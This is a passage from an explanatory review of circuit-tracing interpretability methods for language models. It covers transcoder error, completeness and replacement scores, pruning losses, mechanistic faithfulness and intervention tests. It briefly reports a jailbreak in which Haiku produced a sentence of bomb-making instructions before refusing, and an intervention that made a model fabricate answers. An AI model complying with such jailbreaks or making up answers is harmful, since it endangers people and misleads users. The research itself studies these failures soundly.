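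*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this competition. It traces attention prompt by prompt in three language models, on sentences where the model has to name the person who received something. It found no single circuit for the task. The circuit changed systematically with the structure of the prompt, so a graph from one prompt may not generalise to others. The paper traced only prompts that the models answered correctly.

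In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) return to Haiku to study what individual heads do on ordinary text. They examined the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy, more generally, whatever content is relevant to what comes next, for example in sentiment classification or in a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers are not sure that this is a single behaviour, and say they lack a description precise enough to test.

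Another head does three unrelated things. It tracks line width, connects the pieces of long words, and connects the pieces of years, since Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776". Based on QK attributions for individual examples, the head seemed to handle all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986. So QK attribution can explain a head's attention on one prompt without giving a rule that predicts its attention on other prompts.

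The head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could move between positions through a combination of heads, and compared them with features restricted to one head each. The restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some behaviours over several heads, in which case attributing to each head separately could mislead. But the results are preliminary, and Luger and colleagues still have no confirmed example of this in a real language model. They write that nobody yet knows how to break an attention layer into sparse, interpretable features as transcoders do for MLP layers.

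*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares query-key pairs that match in some respect, such as both relating to fruit, with pairs that don't. The difference isolates the part of an attention head's computation that deals with that property. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, changing that part moved some, but not all, of the attention from one category of word to another, so other features must also contribute. The method finds only properties that researchers already know to look for.

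*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, continuing the training of GPT-2, a small open model, until most of its attention has no effect. On ten pruned attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. However, these simpler graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

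Many researchers still trace circuits without including attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the *circuit-tracer* library, freezes attention patterns as Anthropic did in March 2025. Neuronpedia (2026) has added a version of circuit tracing from OpenMOSS that includes attention.

### Which failures the repair addresses

QK attribution helps most with copied answers and with choices between options in the prompt. It could also help explain why a model did not do something, but only when attention is the reason. If a feature is inactive because others inhibit it at the same position, researchers still need a second prompt for comparison. The method does not help with reasoning that has no decisive token, and it makes long prompts harder to handle because each edge comes with heads and lists of feature pairs. Tracing long internal chains or garbled wording still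 leads to error nodes, as it did with the World War II question.

Kamath and colleagues call their method "a significant qualitative improvement", and the worked examples support this claim. They describe their case studies as first attempts. Neither they nor Luger and colleagues report the share of prompts on which the new graphs give satisfying insight. Several of the case studies revisit prompts that the team had already investigated by hand, so they provide little evidence of how the method would do on new ones.

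We can't estimate the new success rate from the old one, because Anthropic has not said how many of the original failures were due to attention. If attention was the only obstacle on a third of the failed prompts, and the new method solved all of those, the rate would rise from 25% to 50%. If it was the only obstacle on one in fifteen, the rate would rise to 30%.

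## How much stays unexplained when a trace succeeds?

When circuit tracing gives satisfying insight into a prompt, the result is a diagram of a few labelled boxes, like the six supernodes for Dallas, that omits much of what the model did. The transcoder reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten, and researchers then merge many of the remaining features and draw only some of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues measured the losses from the transcoder and from pruning, mostly on their 18-layer research model, but chose not to measure how much the finished diagrams leave out.

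### What the transcoder misses

Reconstruction error is the gap between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's version of them, relative to the size of the real outputs. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and its error averaged about 11.5% across layers. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%. The error is probably higher because Haiku has more to represent, since Ameisen and colleagues found that its features often stand for richer abstractions.

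These percentages may understate the gap, because researchers usually calculate such errors from squared lengths, as in the transcoder's training objective. If Ameisen and colleagues did too, an error of 21.7% means that the missing part of Haiku's MLP output is typically √0.217 ≈ 47% as long as the output. For the 18-layer model, it would be about 34%.

The average error also doesn't show how much the missing part matters for a particular answer. Suppose the transcoder misses a tenth of the activity on the word "Dallas". If that tenth encodes that Dallas is in Texas, the graph has lost the key step, whereas losing the information that the word is capitalized wouldn't matter here, though it might in another graph.

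One way to test whether the errors matter is to run the replacement model without error terms and see if it still gives the same answer as the original model. For the 18-layer model, the two models' most likely token matched on 50% of the selected prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere can derail the whole computation. Even when a prompt fails this test, its graph could explain most of what led to the answer, so they also use two scores that give credit for partial explanations.

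### The completeness and replacement scores

The completeness score measures how much of the input to a graph's nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged so that nodes with more influence on the output count for more. The replacement score measures how much of the output can be traced back to the prompt. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, and the score is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that end at a token.

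Both scores use the influence matrix from the pruning step, where A holds each node's input shares:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The graph has no loops, so the sum ends with its longest path. A matrix inverse avoids adding the terms one by one. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) cancels everything except I, so that sum is the inverse of (I − A). Subtracting I leaves only the paths with at least one step. If the graph covers several possible output tokens, the program averages their rows of B, weighted by each token's probability.

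Take a tiny graph in which the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from a second error node. The influence of each node on the output is then:

- feature: 0.8
- token: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- error node feeding the feature: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- error node feeding the output: 0.2

The replacement score compares the token with the two error nodes:

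0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.40

The completeness score averages over the two nodes that have inputs. The output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the output, and gets 0.5 of its input from non-error nodes:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

Two-thirds of the weighted input is accounted for (the completeness score), but only 40% of the output can be traced to the prompt (the replacement score). Ameisen and colleagues explain that completeness gives more "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations.

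*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from tokens to the output that go entirely through features. Taken literally, this would always be 100%, because error nodes have no incoming edges, so no path from a token can pass through one. The denominator must also include paths that start at error nodes. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that the replacement score equals the total influence of the tokens in the unpruned graph, which is 0.4 in the example.

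A graph's completeness score depends on how the program treats tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs. The calculation above leaves them out. A program that included them and treated them as free of error input would get 2.2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.79 for the same graph. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only if the programs that computed them treat these nodes the same way.

Negative edges raise a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues say one can either take the absolute value of every edge or set negative edges to zero. Suppose a feature receives 10 from other features and −9 from an error node, so its pre-activation is 1. With absolute values, the other features supply 10/19, or 53%, of the input. If negative edges are set to zero, they supply all of it, even though the pre-activation would have been 10 without the error node.

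### The published scores

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, and scores of 0.78 and 0.37 for a set of per-layer transcoders of the same total size. These scores come from graphs for a single example and are not averages. The example appears to be the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a phrase from patent correspondence that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The linked graphs are pruned, and it is unclear whether the scores were computed before or after pruning.

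Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs representative. They also computed average scores for unpruned graphs on short passages of ordinary text, using only 260 passages because generating graphs takes a lot of computation. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding more features also improved them a lot, but with diminishing returns.

On the patent prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37), probably because paths are longer in the per-layer graphs. On the Zagreb analogy, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If non-error nodes supply a share c of the input at every step, then cⁿ of the influence can be traced back through n steps. Using the completeness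 scores as c gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer ones, close to the published replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it shows how a small difference in completeness can accompany a large difference in replacement.

Ameisen and colleagues publish neither a completeness score nor a replacement score for Haiku. Its higher reconstruction error suggests that its graphs would score lower than those of the 18-layer model on comparable prompts. But no formula converts reconstruction error into these scores, and Lindsey and colleagues chose simple prompts for their case studies, which may have raised the scores. They say that error nodes contribute significantly to the Haiku graphs, but without the scores we don't know whether those nodes account for a fifth of the influence on "Austin"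 or half of it. Researchers do publish scores for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), for example, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small ones.

A graph can score high and still be hard for a person to follow. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* traces whole conversation turns rather than single tokens, and both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The paper offers several possible reasons but doesn't test them. One is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. If that is right, the graphs would have become harder to read as their scores improved.

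The scores also count every feature as explained, even if no one can say what it does. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, but say they don't consider them fundamental quantities to optimise.

### The cost of pruning

The same scores can measure what pruning removes, if the removed nodes count as errors. Suppose the tiny graph has two features instead of one, which supply 0.7 and 0.1 of the output's input, and each gets half of its own input from the token. Completeness is still 0.67 and replacement is still 0.40. If pruning removes the smaller feature, the output gets only 0.7 of its input from the remaining nodes. Completeness falls to (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) / 1.7 ≈ 0.62, and replacement falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

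Ameisen and colleagues publish completeness scores for one prompt at four pruning thresholds. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the 18-layer model completes the fictional acronym with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes pruned reduce completeness only slightly. Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, whereas pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. At the default threshold, 30% of the weighted input is missing from the graph, either because the transcoder failed to reproduce it or because pruning removed it.

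A graph with 55 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, so some loss of this kind is worth accepting. But the removed nodes may matter as a group. Suppose fifty features each contribute 0.4% of the influence on an answer, and all of them represent the tone of the conversation. Together they contribute 20%, but pruning could remove them all because each is small, and the graph would then show no effect of tone.

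Some researchers also drop features before pruning starts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, because the others are unlikely to matter and larger graphs don't fit well in memory. Hanna and colleagues offer a similar limit in their software library because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a limit of 7,500 would cover every feature on a prompt of about 32 tokens, but only about a third of them on a prompt of 100. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues similarly explore the most influential nodes first, stop at a target number, and count the unexplored nodes as errors while estimating influence.

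### Supernodes and simplified diagrams

When researchers merge features into supernodes, they lose detail that neither score measures. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode combines a feature for the name "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to several unrelated things. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Grouping them is reasonable if they all help the model say "basketball", but the label "Michael Jordan" describes some of them poorly.

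Merging also simplifies the connections. To draw an arrow between two supernodes, the researchers average the shares of input that the features in the second group get from the first. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more. Suppose a Texas supernode contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from the Dallas features. The second gets 80% of its input from the first Texas feature and 20% from the Dallas features. The arrow from Dallas to Texas then has a weight of

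(1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.53

The diagram shows one arrow of about average strength, and the step from the first Texas feature to the second disappears.

Labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ameisen and colleagues describe a known problem called feature absorption, in which a very specific feature takes over some cases from a more general one. For example, the general feature might respond to every U.S. city except New York and Los Angeles. A researcher who saw it respond to Dallas, Chicago and Boston would naturally label it "U.S. cities" and miss that it excludes the two largest. The mistake would not change the graph's completeness score, which depends on which features are active, not on their labels. Ameisen and colleagues consider mismatches between their interpretations of features and what the features really represent another major source of error.

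The last loss occurs when researchers choose which supernodes to draw. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "intentionally do not measure the sufficiency of these subgraphs" because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, so a low score wouldn't show that a diagram had missed anything interesting.

Readers would still learn something from knowing whether a diagram accounts for 60% or 10% of the influence on the answer, even though the objection to reading the score as a grade is fair. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia already computes both scores for subgraphs of grouped features. Its replacement score, for example, is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through those features.

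Ameisen and colleagues suggest separating interesting omissions from uninteresting ones by tracing a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features that appear in all of them. This would work well for features such as "this is a math problem", but it could also remove parts of the explanation. If each prompt asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, the "say a capital" features would probably appear every time, even though they form one of the two routes to "Austin".

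### What the error terms contain

Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the computation that their transcoders fail to capture "dark matter". They attribute it partly to the transcoders being too small to have a feature for every concept the model might have learned. If size were the only cause, larger transcoders would gradually turn the error nodes into features that people could label.

Engels and colleagues studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a linear function of the model activity an autoencoder was meant to reproduce could predict only about half of its error. They hypothesise that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and that the autoencoder itself introduces the rest. A missing feature would typically be a direction in the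 model's activity, which a linear function can pick out, whereas the autoencoder's own distortions depend on the activity in more complicated ways. If the same is true of transcoders, some of what is in the error nodes is not a hidden part of the model's reasoning, and making the transcoder larger might not remove it.

The errors can still matter for the answer. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to build circuits for subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream damaged performance much more than removing those for MLP and attention outputs. This may be because the residual-stream errors carry information that the features lack, such as whether the subject is plural. Alternatively, removing them may produce a residual stream unlike any the later layers received in training, so those layers stop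 working properly.

Inserting the error terms from a sentence about "the parents" into the same sentence about "the parent" could help tell these apart. If the model then moved towards the plural verb, the error terms would have to contain information about grammatical number. The results of Marks and colleagues don't carry over directly to Anthropic's graphs, because those graphs have error nodes only for MLP outputs.

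The location of errors can matter more than their size. Error nodes covered almost all of the scrambled words in the malware prompt, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the request. A graph can have a completeness score of 0.9 and still be missing the step a researcher cares about.

### Tracing neurons instead

Reconstruction error exists only because the transcoder is an imperfect copy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using the model's own neurons instead. This also removes the need to train a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma-2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million.

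Circuits made of neurons are often considered too large to read. Arora and colleagues argue that this is partly because earlier studies measured the output of each MLP layer instead of its neuron activations. An MLP layer computes the activations, then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers, its output, which it adds to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed most of the remaining gap to autoencoder features by changing how they estimated each neuron's importance.

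They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They chose the most important neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. To see whether a circuit was enough on its own, they set everything outside it to its average activity and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

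faithfulness = (preference with circuit only − baseline) / (preference of full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference when every node is set to its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 6 units, the baseline is 1 and the circuit alone gives 5.5, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also report a completeness score, which is different from the completeness score of an attribution graph. They set the circuit's nodes to their averages and measure how much of the preference remains, so the best possible score is 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. They also repeated the Dallas case study on an instruction-tuned version of the model and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state and could be used to change the answer.

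On this evidence, neurons can work as well as learned features for a narrow task, but it is less clear that they would work for explaining an arbitrary prompt. Explaining a choice between two forms of a verb is a much narrower problem than explaining why the model produced one word out of its entire vocabulary. Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons on their 18-layer model, keeping only those whose activity was above a threshold. Transcoder features did substantially better on accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. The two results are compatible, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on one task, while Ameisen and colleagues wanted units that could explain the model's activity on text in general.

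Without a transcoder there are no error nodes, but the method's approximations now affect the edges. A neuron in Llama responds to its input along a curve, which Arora and colleagues replace with a straight line that matches it on the prompt in question. Suppose the neuron's input is 2, which gives an activation of 1.76. If the input doubled to 4, the straight line would predict 3.52, but the actual activation would be 3.93. Llama's MLP layers also multiply pairs of signals, and the credit for the product has to be divided between them. If signals of 3 and 4 multiply to give 12, the usual calculation credits each signal with all 12, for a total of 24. Arora and colleagues halve the credit at each multiplication to correct the total, but this doesn't show that an equal split reflects how the model uses the two signals.

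Neuron graphs also hold attention weights fixed, so a neuron graph for the Aunt Sally prompt would have the same gap as Anthropic's graph. A researcher still has to work out what each neuron does. A graph of every neuron would have perfect completeness and replacement scores before pruning, because it has no error nodes, but most of its nodes could be polysemantic. Learned features are easier to name, but graphs built from them include error nodes.

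## Does the graph show the mechanism the model uses?

A graph can have almost no error nodes and still show the wrong mechanism. Transcoders learn to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, and different mechanisms can often produce the same outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the graph's mechanism matches the one the original model uses. The completeness and replacement scores don't measure it, because they count every feature as explained, even one that represents a computation the model doesn't perform.

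The Dallas prompt shows how this could happen. Suppose an early MLP layer in Haiku works out "Texas" from "Dallas", and a later one works out "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital". A single cross-layer feature that responds to Dallas in questions about capitals could write "Texas" to the early layer's output and "Austin" to the later one's. Both outputs would be correct, so there would be no error for error nodes to capture, but the graph would lead straight from Dallas to Austin. The mistake would show up only if someone changed the computation, for example by swapping Texas for California between the two layers. Haiku would then say "Sacramento", but the graph would still lead to "Austin".

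When Lindsey and colleagues made this swap, Haiku did output "Sacramento", so the Texas step is probably real. But their graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which could be a shortcut in Haiku or one that the transcoder introduced. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't change the Dallas features.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model, and so fail on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer rather than only the final output, but they say they can't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same. They give a possible example from the Zagreb analogy, where per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen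 and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. A feature's influence in the graph, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the shift better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

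They then tested pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature, applying the change in its own layer and the next two, and measured how much later features' activations changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. The paper does not name the model used for this test, though most of its other measurements are on the 18-layer research model.

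A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a graph ranks five influences from strongest to weakest, and the experiment puts the same five in positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3. The correlation is

1 − 6 × (0² + 0² + 1² + 1² + 2²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.70

A correlation of 0.72 means the graphs are a good guide to which influences are large, but often rank them in the wrong order. Ameisen and colleagues found few pairs with a large predicted influence and no real effect, or the reverse.

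However, influence scores have no sign, so the test ignores whether one feature excites or inhibits another. If a graph got this wrong for a pair of features, the pair could still count as a good prediction. The test also includes some effects on nearby layers, where the intervention method makes agreement likely whatever the model does.

*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, using per-layer transcoders. It reports agreement comparable to the 0.72 for language models. But when the predicted influence was small or moderate, pairs with similar predictions could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so agreement may be lower for a random sample.

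### How well the local replacement model responds to changes

In their most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues compared whole states of the 18-layer model and its local replacement model. The two agree exactly on an unchanged prompt. The researchers made the same change to both at one token position and compared how activity in later layers changed. They tried random changes, changes in the direction that a feature reads, and changes to an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic.

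One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures whether two responses point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the error is the squared length of the difference divided by the squared length of the real response, the two measures are related by

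error = 1 + r² − 2r × (cosine similarity)

where r is the length of the predicted response relative to the real one. A prediction of the right length has r = 1, which gives 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The published figures therefore fit predictions that are about the right size but point somewhat in the wrong direction. If the prediction were three times too long, the error would be 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2, even with the same cosine similarity.

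The discrepancies grow from layer to layer. The direction gradually gets worse, and the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the local replacement model holds the normalisation steps fixed. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model scales it back down, but the local replacement model does not.

Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the model's response to changes and much worse at predicting its size, although they reproduce the MLP outputs more accurately. Researchers could therefore train a larger transcoder, see fewer error nodes and higher completeness scores, and end up with graphs that are a slightly worse guide to how the model responds to changes.

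Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. One explanation is that the case studies test much less precise predictions. A graph passes if suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely, as predicted, even if the graph is wrong about the size of every effect along the way. Anthropic has not published the same measurements for Haiku, where the evidence consists of interventions in selected case studies.

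### What an intervention can prove

An intervention on Haiku can show that a group of features affects the answer, but showing that the effect follows the path in the graph is much harder.

Suppose a graph has an edge from feature A at layer 2 to feature B at layer 4, and another from B to feature C at layer 9. To test the graph, the researchers suppress A and choose a last layer for the intervention, such as layer 5. They calculate in advance what the MLP outputs through layer 5 should be with A suppressed, and hold the outputs at those values. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The drop in B then comes from the same sum as the edge from A to B, so it will match the graph however Haiku uses B. After layer 5, Haiku's layers respond to the change, so the drop in C does test the graph. If the researchers had chosen layer 10, B could not have affected C.

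The researchers hold the outputs in this way to avoid counting a feature's effect twice. A feature at layer 1 can write to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of what layer 3 does may be a response to layer 2, so changing both layers and letting the model run could apply that part twice.

The researchers choose the last layer, and in several experiments they used the one with the largest effect. If each choice had a 5% probability of producing an effect of a given size by chance, ten independent choices would produce at least one such effect with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Neighbouring choices give similar results, so the real risk is lower, but the largest effect still overstates the typical one.

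Researchers also usually change a whole supernode at once. If suppressing six features makes an answer less likely, two of them may be responsible and the other four irrelevant. Testing features separately also has problems. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the supernode that promotes an "A" in the second position contains only one feature. Reversing that feature's activation barely changed the answer, but setting it to minus five times its normal value had an effect.

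Some tests confirm the overall structure of a graph but not its details. In the graph for 36 + 59 on Haiku, some features compute the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The 98 supports the claim that Haiku handles the last digit separately, since the tens digit didn't change. It is weaker evidence of exactly how Haiku combines the two digits, and Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numbers "with a grain of salt".

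Holding attention fixed can even reverse the result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which Haiku gave a sentence of bomb-making instructions and then began to refuse with "However". In the graph, "new sentence" features promote this word. When they set those features to zero with attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, Haiku went on complying with the request. The fixed-attention result alone would suggest that the features affect how Haiku phrases its refusal, but they seem to affect whether it refuses at all.

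Similar problems affect feature interventions outside circuit tracing. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an experiment that seemed to find features controlling when a model should refuse to answer. Switching off 200 chosen features had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. But a check of the answers found that the model had started making things up. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The features did affect refusals, but not for the reason their label suggested.

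### The "unknown name" test

A disagreement between a graph and a test of it can be hard to interpret. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the question about Michael Batkin, the features for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features, so turning them on should have pushed Haiku towards declining the question about Michael Jordan. When they tried this, Haiku did not decline.

The connection may exist but be too weak to matter on this prompt. Suppose, as before, that a "can't answer" feature receives 6 from the assistant features and −5 from the features for known names, and needs more than 3 to become active. If the unfamiliar-name features add 1.5, the total is 2.5 and the feature stays inactive. The graph would then be right about the connection, and the researchers would have been wrong to expect a refusal. But if they add 3, the total is 4 and the feature becomes active, so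 something else must have kept Haiku answering.

Lindsey and colleagues give two general reasons why the results of an intervention may not match a graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the effect it shows, or an indirect path in the graph may not exist in the original model. Checking only whether Haiku refused can't distinguish these problems from a weak connection. Measuring the "can't answer" features would help, because if they had become strongly active while Haiku still answered, the problem would lie between those features and the answer.

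Most of the other tests on this circuit worked. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

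### Does training reward skipped steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that skipped steps are more than occasional accidents, because a transcoder that skips steps can get a better score in training. Training penalises each active feature by

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's output weights put together into one list. The function tanh rises towards 1 and then levels off. Suppose the model first works out "Texas" and then "Austin", and a transcoder uses one feature for each step, with c × ‖W‖ × a equal to 1.5 for both. The penalty is 2 × tanh(1.5) ≈ 1.81. If a single feature writes both outputs, the combined length is √2 times as large, and the penalty is tanh(1.5 × √2) ≈ 0.97. The outputs are the same, but the version that skips a step costs about half as much.

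This saving is limited because shortcuts can require many more features. Suppose a model knows five facts about each of 50 states, and people ask for a state's facts by naming one of 1,000 cities. A transcoder that goes through the states needs 1,000 features for the cities and 250 for the facts. One that skips the states needs 5,000 features, one for each combination of city and fact. The penalty applies only to active features, so a large transcoder can have many of these features, but a small one might not have room for them. This might help explain why Ameisen and colleagues' larger transcoders were slightly less faithful, though they did not test it.

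To show that skipping can happen, the team built a small network by hand, so that they knew its mechanism. Its four inputs are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it determines whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer combines them:

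i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. The network has to compute the first layer's results before it can compute i.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the results of both layers. The transcoder's graph therefore leads directly from the inputs to i. If someone set e to 0 in the example above, the real network would give i = 0, but the graph would still give 1. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps, because their features can't write to later layers.

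When the team published the work online, several readers questioned how much the transcoder's unfaithfulness matters. One cared only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and wanted to see inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder gave the wrong answer. Lange, who trained the transcoder, agreed that this would be a useful test, but replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer to every problem and still work differently. I think a graph with the wrong steps may be good enough to predict a model's answers, but not to find out whether the model reasoned its way to them or recalled them.

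Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether it matters that the graph shows one step. The team replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the problem, and that network used two steps.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the active features of per-layer transcoders were spread evenly across layers. We would expect this if early features were replacing computation that the model does in later layers. But cross-layer transcoders are also meant to replace repeated copies of a feature with one early feature, which would have a similar effect.

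The team also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a well-known software licence, which Gemma-2 2B continues with "sell" after a list of verbs. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to such lists in 11 of 20 new prompts and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features, and suggested that Gemma had memorised the text. The team acknowledges that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one. But the features also affected the wording of a made-up licence that Gemma could not have memorised, which is some evidence that the model uses them.

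Ameisen and colleagues' measurements give less reason to prefer per-layer transcoders. When they perturbed the 18-layer model, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of its response correctly about equally often. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster after that. The team's proposed fix, penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, is also unproven. A reader who tried something like it on Qwen 3, an open model, saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

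Anthropic's researchers illustrate the same problem with a toy model in a note on Transformer Circuits Thread, their interpretability website. They suggest that "Jacobian matching" might help. This means training a transcoder to match both a layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose a layer doubles its input. A transcoder that always outputs 6 is exactly right when the input is 3, but when the input is 4, the layer outputs 8 and the transcoder still outputs 6. Jacobian matching would penalise this transcoder because its output doesn't change with the input. The researchers call their results "very preliminary".

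### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Nobody knows the true mechanism behind most of a language model's answers, so researchers also test their methods on models whose mechanisms they know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a common way of deciding whether an explanation is right, using ten small models built to contain known mechanisms and four tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits in ordinary language models. It studies circuits made of a model's own components, not attribution graphs, so its failure rates don't carry over to Haiku.

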